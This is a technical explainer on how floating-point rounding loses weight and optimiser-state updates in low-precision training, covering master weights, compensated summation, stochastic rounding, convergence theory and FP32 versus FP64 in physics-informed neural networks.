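Weights carry over from one training step to the next, so any part of a weight update that rounding discards is permanently lost unless the program stores it separately. Rounding errors in a matrix product, by contrast, last for one step, because the next step computes the product again from new data.

### When a step disappears

Take a weight $w$ with $2^e\le|w|<2^{e+1}$, in a format with $p$ significand digits. The spacing there is $s=2^{e-p+1}$. The optimiser adds a step $\Delta$, and absorption erases it if it is smaller than half the spacing:

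$$\mathrm{fl}(w+\Delta)=w \quad\text{if}\quad |\Delta|<\frac{s}{2}=u\,2^e.$$

A step of exactly half the spacing is a tie. For a step towards zero from an exact power of two, the limit is half as large because the spacing below that power is half as wide. Relative to the weight, the limit lies between $u/2$ and $u$, so BF16 discards every step smaller than 0.2% of the weight and keeps every step larger than 0.4%.

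A weight of 0.02 lies between $2^{-6}$ and $2^{-5}$, where the BF16 spacing is $2^{-13}$, or about 0.000122. A step has to exceed half that spacing, about 0.000061, to change the weight, so a step of 0.00001 has no effect. A thousand such steps should raise the weight to 0.03, but it stays at 0.02. In FP32, the spacing at 0.02 is $2^{-29}$, about $1.9\times10^{-9}$, and the same step moves the weight by more than 5,000 spacings.

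Adam moves a weight with a steady gradient by about the learning rate $\eta$ at each step. In BF16, the weight stops changing when $2^e$, the largest power of two no greater than its magnitude, exceeds $256\,\eta$. At $\eta=3\times10^{-4}$, this affects only weights with magnitudes of at least 0.125. If the schedule lowers $\eta$ to $3\times10^{-5}$, the limit falls to 0.0078. About 70% of weights exceed this limit if their standard deviation is 0.02, as at GPT-2's initialisation. A run can therefore appear to train normally at first, then stall as the learning rate decays.

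Small batches make the problem worse if they come with smaller steps. Ten steps of 0.00001 leave the weight of 0.02 unchanged, while a single step of 0.0001 moves it to the next BF16 value. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) points out that many small updates to BF16 weights therefore no longer approximate one large update.

### Master weights, compensated summation and stochastic rounding

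The standard remedy is to keep an FP32 master copy of the weights, as in mixed-precision training. Small updates accumulate in the master copy, but the BF16 working copy changes only when a master weight crosses the midpoint between two adjacent BF16 numbers. This lag can matter in reinforcement learning, where, according to *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026), the out-of-date working copy generates the training text.

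A master copy takes 4 extra bytes per weight, or 28 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters. Systems with master weights usually keep Adam's two averages in FP32 as well, which takes 8 bytes per weight instead of 4. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, measured 3.02 GiB of memory in FP32 and 1.51 GiB in BF16 for one block of a 6.7-billion-parameter model, including its gradients and Adam averages.

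Compensated summation, also called Kahan summation, keeps the weight in BF16 and stores what rounding removed in a second BF16 number $c$. Each step adds the stored remainder to the new update:

$$y=\Delta+c,\qquad w'=\mathrm{fl}(w+y),\qquad c'=y-(w'-w).$$

For the weight of 0.02 and steps of 0.00001, $c$ grows for six steps while $w$ stays the same. On the seventh step, $y$ reaches 0.00007, which is more than half the spacing, so $w$ moves up by 0.000122. The new remainder is $-0.000052$ because the weight has moved too far. After that, $w$ moves about once every 12 steps, which is the correct average rate.

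Storing the remainder $c$ takes 2 bytes per weight. BF16 rounds $c$ too, since $c$ can grow to half the spacing of $w$, and BF16 values of that size have their own spacing. In the example, compensation still loses steps below about $1.2\times10^{-7}$, a limit roughly 500 times lower than without it.

Stochastic rounding needs no second number. A step $\Delta$ smaller than the spacing either moves the weight by a full spacing, with probability $|\Delta|/s$, or leaves it alone. For a step of 0.00001 at 0.02, the probability is 8.2%, so the weight moves about once every 12 steps, as with compensated summation, but at random times. After $N$ such steps, the expected change and its standard deviation are

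$$N\,s\cdot\frac{\Delta}{s}=N\Delta,\qquad s\sqrt{N\,\frac{\Delta}{s}\Big(1-\frac{\Delta}{s}\Big)}.$$

After 100 steps, the weight has moved by 0.001 on average, with a typical error of a third of that distance. After 1,000 steps, it has moved by 0.01 on average, with a typical error of about a tenth of that distance.

The noise is more noticeable when the gradient keeps changing sign. Exact steps that switch between $+\Delta$ and $-\Delta$ have a variance of $\Delta^2$, but stochastic rounding raises it to $s|\Delta|$, which is 12 times as large in the example. This ratio, $s/|\Delta|$, falls as the learning rate rises, so rounding adds relatively less noise to larger steps.

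| Method for a BF16 weight of 0.02 | Extra memory per weight | Smallest step that has an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Round to nearest | none | $6.1\times10^{-5}$ |
| FP32 master weight | 4 bytes | $9.3\times10^{-10}$ |
| Compensated summation | 2 bytes | about $1.2\times10^{-7}$ |
| Stochastic rounding from FP32 | none | $9.3\times10^{-10}$, on average |

### Stochastic rounding from 2015 to language models

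Researchers knew about lost updates long before large language models. *Stochastic rounding and reduced-precision fixed-point arithmetic for solving neural ordinary differential equations* (2019) reviews early experiments on small networks. In one, training began to fail below 12 bits because most weight updates were too small to change the weights. With random rounding in parts of the backward pass, 4 bits were enough. In another, stochastic rounding let 16-bit fixed-point numbers, which are evenly spaced, nearly match 32-bit floating point, while round to nearest gave very poor accuracy. Filip and colleagues credit Gupta and colleagues' *Deep Learning with Limited Numerical Precision* (2015) with showing that stochastic rounding helps prevent small updates from being lost.

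The first results with BF16 language models were less convincing. In *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020), Zamirai and colleagues tried both compensated summation and stochastic rounding. According to the summary in *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* (Ozkara, Yu and Park, 2025), the perplexity of BERT-base, a small language model, was still 7% worse with stochastic rounding than with mixed precision. A later test on a 420-million-parameter model found that loss was 2% higher with stochastic rounding. Both studies used the same learning rate for stochastic rounding and mixed precision.

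Ozkara and colleagues suspected that stochastic rounding needs a higher learning rate. They illustrate this with a weight that has to travel one spacing. The first two steps are half a spacing each, and every later step is a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of a spacing. In exact arithmetic, the weight arrives after two steps. Under stochastic rounding, there is a one-in-four chance that neither of the large steps moves it, and it then has to wait about $1/\varepsilon$ more steps. The average is

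$$\frac32+\frac{1}{4\varepsilon},$$

which is 26.5 steps for $\varepsilon=0.01$. Stochastic rounding is right on average at every single step, but if the learning rate decays, a weight that falls behind early has trouble catching up.

In their main experiments, Ozkara and colleagues trained five language models on 20 to 49 billion tokens and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. The stochastic-rounding runs kept weights, gradients and Adam's averages in BF16, and used stochastic rounding only for the final weight update. The mixed-precision runs used PyTorch's automatic mode, which keeps the weights in FP32.

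| Parameters | Perplexity: BF16, stochastic updates | Perplexity: mixed precision | Perplexity: BF16, round to nearest | Learning rate, stochastic / mixed ($\times10^{-4}$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.07 | 14.45 | 16.38 | 7 / 3 |
| 770 million | 12.63 | 12.83 | 15.28 | 7 / 2 |
| 1.3 billion | 10.46 | 10.48 | 11.81 | 4 / 4 |
| 2.7 billion | 10.22 | 10.31 | 11.67 | 5 / 4 |
| 6.7 billion | 10.05 | 10.11 | 11.64 | 5.5 / 3.6 |

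Plain BF16 was 13% to 19% worse than mixed precision. Changing how the program rounds the weight update, together with a suitable learning rate, closed the gap. BF16 with the changed rounding led mixed precision by less than 1% for the three larger models, so it is safer to call the two methods equal. Mixed precision diverged at the higher learning rate in three of the five cases. Ozkara and colleagues conjecture that the rounding noise makes successive gradients less correlated, which would stabilise Adam, but they show this only in a simplified model.

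Stochastic rounding was 7% to 54% faster than automatic mixed precision, but only 3% to 6% faster than a scheme that computes almost everything in BF16 and keeps FP32 master weights. It used 11% to 30% less memory than automatic mixed precision. Although each weight took half as many bytes, total memory use fell by less than half because activations also take up memory.

If several devices each train a copy of the model and draw their own random numbers for stochastic rounding, the same update can round up on one device and down on another, and the copies drift apart. Ozkara and colleagues prevent this by giving every device the same random numbers for the weight update. Without shared random numbers, large learning rates tended to cause divergence and small ones led to a worse final loss.

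*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* also finds that stochastic rounding brings BF16 weights close to FP32 weights in pretraining, even at the smallest batch sizes, where updates are most likely to be lost. A fine-tuning test with Adafactor, an optimiser that uses less memory than Adam, showed no statistically significant difference.

### How many random bits an update needs

Hardware usually implements stochastic rounding by adding random bits to the low-order bits it will drop and then truncating. Converting from FP32 to BF16 drops 16 bits, so exact stochastic rounding needs 16 random bits. With only $r$ random bits, a simple implementation ignores all dropped bits beyond the first $r$.

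Three random bits are too few for stochastic rounding to update the weight of 0.02 without bias. A step of 0.00001 away from zero raises the weight by 0.082 of a spacing. Three bits can represent only multiples of 1/8, so 0.082 is truncated to zero and the step is always lost. A step of the same size towards zero leaves the weight 0.918 of a spacing above its lower neighbour. This is truncated to 7/8, so the weight moves down with probability 12.5% instead of 8.2%. Weights are therefore pulled towards zero, because steps away from it are lost and steps towards it are too large on average.

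Fitzgibbon and Felix (2025), in *On Stochastic Rounding with Few Random Bits*, calculate that this bias averages $2^{-(r+1)}$ of a spacing. Their correction first rounds the number to the nearest value with $r$ extra digits, then adds the random bits. With this correction, the weight in the example moves with probability 12.5% in either direction. The step is still too large, but the errors are no longer biased towards one sign.

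They tested this on a 354-million-parameter GPT-2 with 8-bit weights and no master copy, using three random bits where four would have been exact. The final loss was 4.06 with the biased version and 3.14 with the corrected one, compared with 2.74 for 16-bit weights. Fitzgibbon and Felix did not retune the learning rate, which may account for part of the gap between the corrected version and 16-bit weights. In a much smaller model, round to nearest stalled, the biased version diverged with only one bit missing, and the corrected version matched the 16-bit baseline's lowest loss.

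Current chips provide enough random bits for stochastic rounding of BF16 weights. *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (El Arar, Fasi and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's Blackwell uses 16 random bits to convert FP32 to BF16 and 13 to convert it to FP16, which makes stochastic rounding exact in both cases for numbers in the normal range. Fewer bits might be enough, since the rule of thumb for sums suggests 9 for a weight that receives 100,000 updates.

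The rounding circuit is small compared with the arithmetic units it serves. *Training with Fewer Bits* (2025) estimates its size on a reprogrammable chip for conversions from FP32 to FP8. Round to nearest takes 9 lookup tables, the basic logic elements of such a chip. Stochastic rounding with a 6-bit random generator takes 9 lookup tables and 6 one-bit registers. An FP8 multiply-add unit needs 223 lookup tables and 140 registers, and 256 such units can share 32 rounding circuits.

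Generating random numbers in software can be far slower. Google's TPU v5p produces them on its vector unit, which is much slower than its matrix unit. In *Efficient Quantization Training with Stochastic Rounding via Structured Subspace Randomness*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) found that stochastic rounding of gradients could make a feedforward block in 8-bit integers run at 0.58 times the speed of BF16. They recovered the speed by using one random number for all the gradient entries of a token and then subtracting the average error this causes. With this method, full training steps were 1.24 to 1.32 times as fast as in BF16.

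This problem is less severe for weight updates, because a program rounds each weight only once per optimiser step but rounds a gradient entry for every token and every layer output. Ozkara and colleagues report practically no slowdown from stochastic rounding of the updates.

### Adam's stored averages

Adam's running averages are also sums that change a little at each step, so they can lose updates in the same way. Suppose a program computes everything in FP32 but stores the average of squared gradients, $v$, in BF16. One step changes it by

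$$v_t-v_{t-1}=(1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2-v_{t-1}).$$

With $\beta_2=0.999$, even a gradient of zero lowers Adam's second-moment estimate $v$ by only 0.1%. BF16 discards any change below 0.2%, so $v$ can't decay. It can rise only when $g_t^2$ is at least three to five times $v$. If a weight's gradients shrink from 0.01 to 0.001, $\sqrt v$ stays near 0.01, and Adam keeps taking steps a tenth of the proper size.

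Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training*, calculate how often $v$ stays unchanged. They assume that a weight's gradients follow a normal distribution with mean zero and that $v$ has settled at their average square. Half a BF16 spacing is typically 0.27% of $v$, and the step is 0.1% of $v$ times $(g_t^2/v-1)$. The stored value therefore stays the same whenever

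$$\left|\frac{g_t^2}{v}-1\right|<2.71,$$

which happens in 94.6% of steps. The other 5.4% all raise $v$. In measurements on three kinds of language model with 60 million to 7 billion parameters, the observed shares differed from the predictions by at most 2.8 percentage points.

The average responds better at the start of training because it begins at zero, so early changes are large relative to its size. By the formula for this phase, 45% of updates have no effect after 100 steps and 87% after 1,000. Resetting the averages to zero from time to time may therefore help. Resetting too often throws away useful averaging, so Topollai and Choromanska derive a reset period that balances the two effects.

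The table below gives their predictions and the losses from a 100-million-parameter model. In these runs, only Adam's averages were in low precision, and everything else was in FP32. With those averages also in FP32, the loss was 3.155.

| Storage of the averages | Steps that leave $v$ unchanged: nearest / stochastic | Derived reset period | Loss: nearest | Loss: stochastic | Loss: resets | Loss: both | Memory saved on averages |
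|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 94.6% / 82.5% | 1,116 steps | 3.181 | 3.156 | 3.158 | 3.155 | 50% |
| FP8 | nearly 100% / 98.9% | 320 steps | 3.193 | 3.160 | 3.159 | 3.155 | 75% |
| FP4 | nearly 100% / 99.4% | 224 steps | 3.199 | 3.182 | 3.166 | 3.160 | 87.5% |

In BF16, stochastic rounding alone closed all but 0.001 of the gap, so Topollai and Choromanska understate its effect when they call it a partial fix because it still leaves $v$ unchanged in most steps. Leaving $v$ unchanged is harmless if the occasional changes are large enough to compensate, as they are on average under stochastic rounding. Resets help more in FP4, where each change is so coarse that the noise also becomes a problem. With FP32 averages, resets raised the loss slightly, to 3.161, so their benefit comes from undoing the effects of rounding.

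The gains were larger in the main experiments. For a 350-million-parameter model, stochastic rounding and resets together lowered the loss from 2.99 to 2.92 with BF16 averages and from 3.02 to 2.92 with FP8. With SOAP, an optimiser that keeps additional averages, the loss fell from 4.15 to 3.23 in FP8.

These figures are all for $\beta_2=0.999$, but many language models use 0.95. At 0.95, each step changes $v$ 50 times as much, and the same formula predicts that fewer than 3% of BF16 updates have no effect. Ozkara and colleagues used 0.95, which helps explain why they could keep Adam's averages in BF16 without trouble. In FP8, the formula predicts that about 54% of updates still have no effect.

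The average of the gradients themselves, $m$, is less likely to lose updates to rounding. With $\beta_1=0.9$, BF16 loses a change to $m$ only if the new gradient is within about 4% of the old average. Frequent losses do more harm to training when they affect $m$, however. When Topollai and Choromanska skipped updates at random in a 60-million-parameter model, skipping those of $m$ destabilised training far more than skipping those of $v$. This is plausible because $m$ sets the direction of the step, while $v$ only sets its size.

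### The best learning rate for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a new task, usually with small learning rates, so BF16 weights lose many of their updates. To save memory, some programs train only the last $k$ blocks of a transformer. Chen and colleagues found that the best learning rate then falls as $1/k$ with FP32 master weights, but only as $1/\sqrt k$ when the program updates BF16 weights directly.

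The lost-update condition accounts for the difference. To first order, one step lowers the loss by

$$\eta\,D_k\,\phi(\eta),$$

where $D_k$ is the combined contribution of the $k$ blocks and $\phi$ is the share of the effect that survives rounding. The blocks contribute about equally, so $D_k$ is proportional to $k$. Chen and colleagues assume that the best learning rate keeps the loss reduction per step about the same for every $k$. With FP32 master weights, $\phi=1$, so $k\eta$ has to stay constant and $\eta$ is proportional to $1/k$.

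In BF16, a step of a given size survives rounding only at weights whose magnitude is below a limit proportional to the learning rate $\eta$. Weights cluster around zero, so the share below a small limit is roughly proportional to that limit. Lowering $\eta$ therefore shrinks every step and also reduces the number of weights that move. The share of updates that survive, $\phi$, is thus proportional to $\eta$, so $k\eta^2$ has to stay constant and $\eta$ must scale as $1/\sqrt k$. In measurements during training, $\phi$ grew linearly with $\eta$, as expected, until nearly all updates survived.

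For supervised fine-tuning of the 16-block Llama-3.2-1B, the best rates were as follows.

| Blocks trained | FP32 master weights | Direct BF16 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.1\times10^{-5}$ | $1.2\times10^{-4}$ |
| 16 | $5.4\times10^{-6}$ | $3.1\times10^{-5}$ |

The pattern held for models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, in supervised fine-tuning and in training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model, the fitted exponents were $-0.80$ for FP32 and $-0.57$ for BF16. The FP32 exponent is somewhat far from the predicted $-1$, but neighbouring learning rates gave almost the same reward, so the best FP32 learning rate is hard to locate. Direct FP16 updates also followed the $1/\sqrt k$ rule. Nearly all of them survived rounding at learning rates eight times lower than in BF16, as expected because FP16 has three more significand bits.

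Two further tests suggest that rounding the weights is the cause. The $1/\sqrt k$ rule still held when gradients and Adam's averages stayed in FP32 and updates were applied directly to BF16 weights. Replacing round to nearest with stochastic rounding restored a rule of approximately $1/k$, and the best rates dropped to the FP32 level. Chen and colleagues ran the stochastic-rounding test on only one model and one dataset, but it changed nothing except the rounding rule.

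The result matters when practitioners tune the learning rate on one block to save time and then scale it for the whole model. With 32 blocks and direct BF16 updates, the $1/k$ rule gives a rate 5.7 times too low, so rounding discards even more of the updates.

With a suitable learning rate, direct BF16 updates can work well in fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues trained all 32 blocks of a 6.7-billion-parameter coding model in BF16 and in FP32, and each version solved 64.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. On a stricter version of the test, the BF16 model scored 57.3% and the FP32 model 57.9%. In experiments by Ozkara and colleagues, pretraining in BF16 with round to nearest did much worse, even with a tuned learning rate. Fine-tuning is probably less affected because a pretrained model needs only small changes, so it can adapt even if many of its weights never move.

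## How close to a minimum rounding lets an optimiser get

Lost updates can stop an optimiser well short of a minimum. An example is gradient descent in BF16 on $f(x)=(x-1)^2/2$, starting from $x=2$ with a learning rate of 0.01. The minimum is at $x=1$ and the gradient is $x-1$, so each step should shorten the distance to the minimum by 1%.

Suppose gradient descent minimises $(x-1)^2/2$ in BF16, starting at $x = 2$ with a learning rate of 0.01. BF16 numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart, or about 0.0078. The first step, 0.01, rounds to one spacing, and so does every later step until $x$ reaches 1.390625 after 78 steps. The next step is about 0.0039, which is half a spacing. Round to nearest breaks the tie towards the even neighbour, which is the current value, so $x$ stops moving. Exact arithmetic would bring it within 0.0001 of the minimum after 1,000 steps. The gradient at the stopping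 point is exact in BF16, and the error comes from rounding when the optimiser subtracts the step from $x$.

A smaller learning rate stops the run earlier.

| Learning rate | Where BF16 stops |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03 |
| 0.01 | 1.39 |
| 0.005 | 1.78 |
| 0.003 | 2.00 (it never moves) |

For a function with curvature (second derivative) $h$, the step at distance $d$ from the minimum is $\eta h d$. The run stops once this is about half the spacing $s$, at a distance of

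$$d=\frac{s}{2\eta h}\le\frac{u\,|x|}{\eta h}.$$

With many weights, the largest curvature $L$ in any direction limits the learning rate, because gradient descent diverges if $\eta$ exceeds $2/L$. At $\eta=1/L$, a weight whose own curvature is only $\mu$ can stop at a relative distance of up to $(L/\mu)\,u$ from the minimum, where $L/\mu$ is the condition number of the minimisation problem. At a condition number of 256, the error in BF16 can be as large as the weight.

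With stochastic rounding, the iterate in the example keeps moving from 1.39 and reaches exactly 1, where the gradient is zero, after about 450 more steps on average.

### Convergence theorems for gradient descent

Xia, Massei and colleagues (2022), in *On the influence of stochastic roundoff errors and their bias*, analyse three rounding errors per step: one in the gradient, one in its product with the learning rate and one in the final subtraction. They assume that $f$ is convex with curvature at most $L$, and that the error in each gradient entry $g_i$ is at most $cu(|g_i|+1)$, where $c$ depends on how the program computes the gradient. In exact arithmetic, with $\eta\le1/L$, the loss after $k$ steps satisfies

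$$f(x_k)-f^*\le\frac{2L\,\|x_0-x^*\|^2}{4+L\eta k},$$

where $x^*$ is the minimiser and $f^*$ the minimum. Under stochastic rounding, while the steps are still large enough to survive round to nearest, their theorem gives nearly the same rate:

$$\mathbb E\,[f(x_k)-f^*]\le\frac{2L\,\chi^2}{4+L\eta k\,(1-2a)}.$$

Here $\chi$ is the largest distance from the minimiser during the run, and $a$ is a number between 0 and 1/2. It must be chosen so that the unit roundoff is at most $a/(c+4a+4)$ and the expected size of the gradient stays above $(2+\sqrt a)\sqrt n\,cu/a$, where $n$ is the number of weights. Below that size, the error in the computed gradient can be comparable to the gradient itself, so the theorem guarantees progress only to a neighbourhood of the minimum. If the gradients are exact, $c=0$ and this limit disappears.

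Xia and colleagues' general theorem also covers round to nearest, but only while $u$ is small compared with the progress per step, so it does not apply to the stall in the example.

The proof for stochastic rounding has a gap. It treats the error of the final subtraction as harmless because its mean is zero. On a curved function, though, the spread of the errors raises the expected loss by up to $L/2$ times their variance. A separate result for steps that round to nearest would lose does include this variance. With exact gradients, the expected loss changes in one step by at most

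$$-\eta\,\mathbb E\,\|g\|^2+u^2L\,\mathbb E\,\|x\|^2.$$

The loss therefore keeps falling on average while the gradient is larger than about $u\|x\|\sqrt{L/\eta}$. With round to nearest, the optimiser can stall at gradients of up to $u\|x\|/\eta$, which is ten times larger for $L=1$ and $\eta=0.01$. The condition stated in the paper is stricter than this proof requires.

Xia and colleagues also propose biasing the rounding. Their signed version adds a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ to the probability of rounding in the direction that lowers the loss. In the example, setting $\varepsilon=0.1$ reduces the average number of steps needed to get from 1.39 to 1 from 450 to about 175. The benefit is largest where round to nearest would stall, because the bias adds $\varepsilon$ times the spacing to the expected step, however small the gradient is. For larger steps, the theorem guarantees little benefit,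 because biased rounding of the product changes the factor $1-2a$ by at most $4\varepsilon u$, which is 0.0016 in BF16 at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

In the experiments, gradient descent on 1,000-dimensional quadratic functions in BF16 stalled at the first step under round to nearest, while stochastic rounding closely followed FP32. On one function, the relative error after 4,000 steps was 1.50 with stochastic rounding and 0.12 with signed bias at $\varepsilon=0.4$. Training a handwritten-digit classifier in the 8-bit format E5M2 stalled after 10 passes through the data under round to nearest. Training in FP32 reached a test error of 8.6% after 150 passes, and signed bias with $\varepsilon=0.1$ reached the same error after 84. Larger values of $\varepsilon$ made training overshoot.

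The theorem does not cover these 8-bit runs, because $u=1/8$ exceeds $a/(c+4a+4)$ for every allowed $a$. The comparison is also only with plain gradient descent. On stalled weights, the biased method behaves like an optimiser that uses only the gradient's sign. Adam also enlarges small steps, so it might gain much less from the biased method.

Faster convergence is possible under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality,

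$$\|\nabla f(x)\|^2\ge2\mu\,(f(x)-f^*),$$

which lets the gradient vanish only at a global minimum but does not require convexity. In exact arithmetic, the gap $f-f^*$ then shrinks by a factor of at least $1-\eta\mu$ per step. Xia, Hochstenbach and Massei (2023), in *On the Convergence of the Gradient Descent Method*, study this case for evenly spaced fixed-point numbers. Fixed-point subtraction is exact, so an update disappears earlier, when the product of learning rate and gradient rounds to zero.

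Stochastic rounding preserves the convergence factor $1-\eta\mu$ on average while every entry of the step size times the gradient is large compared with the spacing between representable numbers. Once some entries are smaller, the guaranteed convergence can be slightly slower, and biased rounding again gives a tighter bound. The proofs assume that rounding never reverses the sign of a gradient entry, which can fail once the gradient is down to about $\sqrt n$ spacings.

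### Adam with rounded weights and averages

*A Convergence Analysis of Adaptive Optimizers under Floating-point Quantization* (Tang, Li and Zou, 2026) analyses Adam with rounding in the gradients, both running averages and the working copy of the weights. The master weights stay in full precision, so the theorem doesn't cover the stall in the example. The theorem assumes that each relative rounding error is at most $q$ and that nothing overflows or underflows, but the rounding need not be unbiased. The loss need not be convex, but its gradient has to change smoothly and stay bounded.

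Over $T$ steps, with $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ and $1-\beta_2$ proportional to $1/T$, the expected gradient norm falls as $T^{-1/4}$ up to logarithmic factors, the same rate as without rounding. This rate requires relative errors of order $1/T$ in the gradients and the average $m$, and of order $1/T^2$ in the weights and the average of squared gradients, $v$.

The strict requirements for weights and $v$ have different causes. An error in the working weights makes the program compute the gradient at the wrong point. This displacement is $q$ times the size of the weight, and the proof has to allow for weights that keep growing during training. Tang and colleagues note that $1/T$ would be enough if the weights stayed bounded, as they often do.

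An error in $v$ enters the next value of $v$ and builds up from step to step. The bound contains the term

$$-\ln\big(\beta_2(1-q)\big)\approx(1-\beta_2)+q,$$

so in the worst case rounding shortens the memory of the average. With $\beta_2=0.999$, $1-\beta_2$ is 0.001, but $q$ is about 0.004 in BF16. Adam then divides by $\sqrt v$, which magnifies errors where $v$ is small.

With all constants set to 1, the theorem's conditions are met only at far higher precision than practitioners use. For $T = 100{,}000$ steps, $1/T$ corresponds to about 17 significand bits and $1/T^2$ to about 33, while BF16 has 8 and FP32 has 24. But these conditions are sufficient, not necessary. The proof doesn't account for errors cancelling, and it lets the memory of $v$ grow with the length of the run, whereas practitioners fix $\beta_2$ at 0.95 to 0.999, which gives a memory of 20 to 1,000 steps.

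With a fixed number of digits, the theorem guarantees only that Adam reaches a neighbourhood of a point with zero gradient. Tang and colleagues leave open the question of why moderate fixed precision is enough in practice. In their tests on the Rosenbrock function, a standard optimisation problem with a curved valley, keeping more digits led to a smaller gradient after 10,000 steps of Adam. A small language model with 26 million parameters trained almost as well with a moderate number of digits as in full precision.

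### When minibatch noise hides rounding error

Most training computes each gradient from a minibatch, a small random sample of the data, so the gradient varies from step to step. This noise can hide rounding error. We can move the minimum of the example to 1.5, so that the spacing is the same on both sides, and add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each gradient. At a learning rate of 0.01, the noise changes each step by about 0.01, which is more than one BF16 spacing. Even at the minimum, about 70% of the steps are larger than half a spacing. Round to nearest rounds some steps up and others down, and on average $x$ moves by almost exactly the right amount.

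A batch 100 times larger reduces the noise to 0.1 and the variation in each step to 0.001. At a distance of 0.1 from the minimum, only about one step in 550 now moves $x$, and progress is about 70 times slower than in exact arithmetic. Dividing the learning rate by ten instead has a similar effect, because it shrinks the noisy steps but not the spacing between representable numbers. Rounding therefore matters most with large batches and late in a run.

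Stochastic rounding avoids the stall but adds noise. In the example with small batches, it raises the variance of each step by about 10%. With large batches, the rounding noise has five times the variance of the minibatch noise, and $x$ typically ends up 0.018 from the minimum instead of 0.007.

Tang and colleagues' bound for the optimiser Muon separates the two effects. Its minibatch term shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size, while its rounding terms don't depend on the batch size. Noise also doesn't mask a gradient error that always has the same sign. If rounding adds 0.01 to every gradient in the example, the run settles 0.01 from the true minimum, whatever the batch size.

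### Physics-informed networks in FP32 and FP64

Scientific machine learning often lacks the minibatch noise that can protect an optimiser from the effects of rounding. A physics-informed neural network takes a position and a time and approximates the solution of a differential equation there. Its loss measures how badly the output violates the equation at a set of collocation points, and how badly it violates the initial and boundary conditions. Training often uses all the points at every step, and users want errors far below 1%.

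The usual optimiser, L-BFGS, is a quasi-Newton method, which estimates the curvature of the loss from changes in the gradient. In one dimension the estimate is

$$h\approx\frac{g_{k+1}-g_k}{x_{k+1}-x_k}.$$

Near a minimum, large contributions from different collocation points cancel in the gradient, so the gradient's absolute rounding error doesn't shrink as the gradient does. If two gradients differ by $10^{-6}$ and each is off by $10^{-7}$, the curvature estimated from their difference can be wrong by 20%. Rounding errors in FP64 are about 500 million times smaller than in FP32.

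*Comparison of neural and spline representations for physics-informed learning* (2026) gives the same reason for testing FP64, which cut the error on a Poisson equation about tenfold. In *Preconditioning and Numerical Stability in Neural Network Training for Parametric PDEs* (2026), the curvature-based methods L-BFGS and natural gradient descent gave significantly different results in FP32 and FP64, while results with SGD and Adam changed little. In 16-bit arithmetic, Adam did better than both curvature-based methods.

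L-BFGS also compares losses at several trial points along its search direction, so the loss function must stay the same during the search. The textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) therefore recommends starting with Adam on changing collocation points and finishing with L-BFGS on fixed points in FP64. It adds that FP32 loses much of the accuracy of a tanh network's second derivatives, which many equations require.

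In *FP64 is All You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the most sweeping case for FP64. They trained plain networks on four equations known to cause failures, using the same 10,201 collocation points in both formats.

| Equation | Relative error, FP32 | Relative error, FP64 |
|---|---|---|
| Convection | 69% | 0.6% |
| Reaction | 98% | 2.7% |
| Wave | 27% | 0.8% |
| Allen–Cahn | 97% | 1.6% |

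Xu and colleagues took a network that had stalled in FP32 on the convection equation and trained it in FP64 for 2,000 more iterations. Both loss and error fell, so the FP32 run had not reached a local minimum, which researchers had often blamed for such failures.

Their explanation of the stall is less convincing. L-BFGS stops when its progress drops below a tolerance, here $10^{-7}$, and they point out that this is smaller than FP32's machine epsilon of $1.2\times10^{-7}$. But machine epsilon is relative to the size of the number being rounded. The convection loss in FP32 was about 0.013, and rounding a number of that size changes it by less than $10^{-9}$, so rounding the final loss value can't account for the stop. Errors that build up while the program computes the residuals and gradients are a more likely cause.

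*Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone* (He and Yuan, 2026) varied precision, stopping tolerance and network type separately. On the convection equation, where a run counted as successful if its error was below 5%, FP64 raised a plain network's successes only from none of five runs to one. The count understates the effect, because errors of 80% to 101% in FP32 fell to between 4.5% and 8% in four of the five FP64 runs. The fifth run's error was still 74%. Tightening the tolerance lowered the error but made runs take much longer, and it didn't change the number of successes. A different network trained with an extra loss term succeeded in two of five runs in FP32 and three in FP64.

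A second objection is that some of these failures are overfitting. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, found networks that satisfied the equation at the collocation points but not between them. With only 144 points, training on the wave equation failed even in FP64. Penalising steep changes in the residual made that training succeed, and it also made training on the convection equation succeed in FP32.

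For the Allen–Cahn equation, by contrast, the training loss and the loss at other points stalled together in FP32, and switching to FP64 removed the stall, as one would expect if rounding were the limit. Overfitting doesn't explain all of Xu and colleagues' results either, since their FP32 and FP64 runs used the same number of points. The lowest errors came from combining FP64 with the penalty.

In other tests too, the benefit of FP64 depended on the problem and the method. In *Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning* (Morrow, Fu and colleagues, 2026), five common architectures failed on a high-frequency sound field even with FP64 and a curvature-aware optimiser, while a shallow network built from polynomials succeeded. The shallow network needed both FP64 and that optimiser for the higher vibrations of a beam. In *PINNeval* (2026), FP64 changed the error of one modern architecture,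 trained with the optimiser SOAP, only by small factors and did not always reduce it. *TINNs* (2026) reports small, inconsistent gains from FP64 on the Burgers equation, with training up to ten times slower for large models.

Better conditioning can remove much of the need for extra precision. *An Optimisation Framework for the Well-Conditioned Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) presents an optimiser that solved the Burgers equation in FP32 in 9.8 seconds, with a relative error of $4.75\times10^{-7}$, about eight times the unit roundoff. This fits the stopping distance of $(L/\mu)\,u$ for gradient descent, which a method can reduce by lowering either the condition number $L/\mu$ or the unit roundoff $u$. *Curvature-aware dynamic precision approach for physics-informed neural networks* (2026) describes a compromise that uses FP64 in phases of high curvature and FP32 in the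 rest.

### Matrix roots and Newton–Schulz iterations

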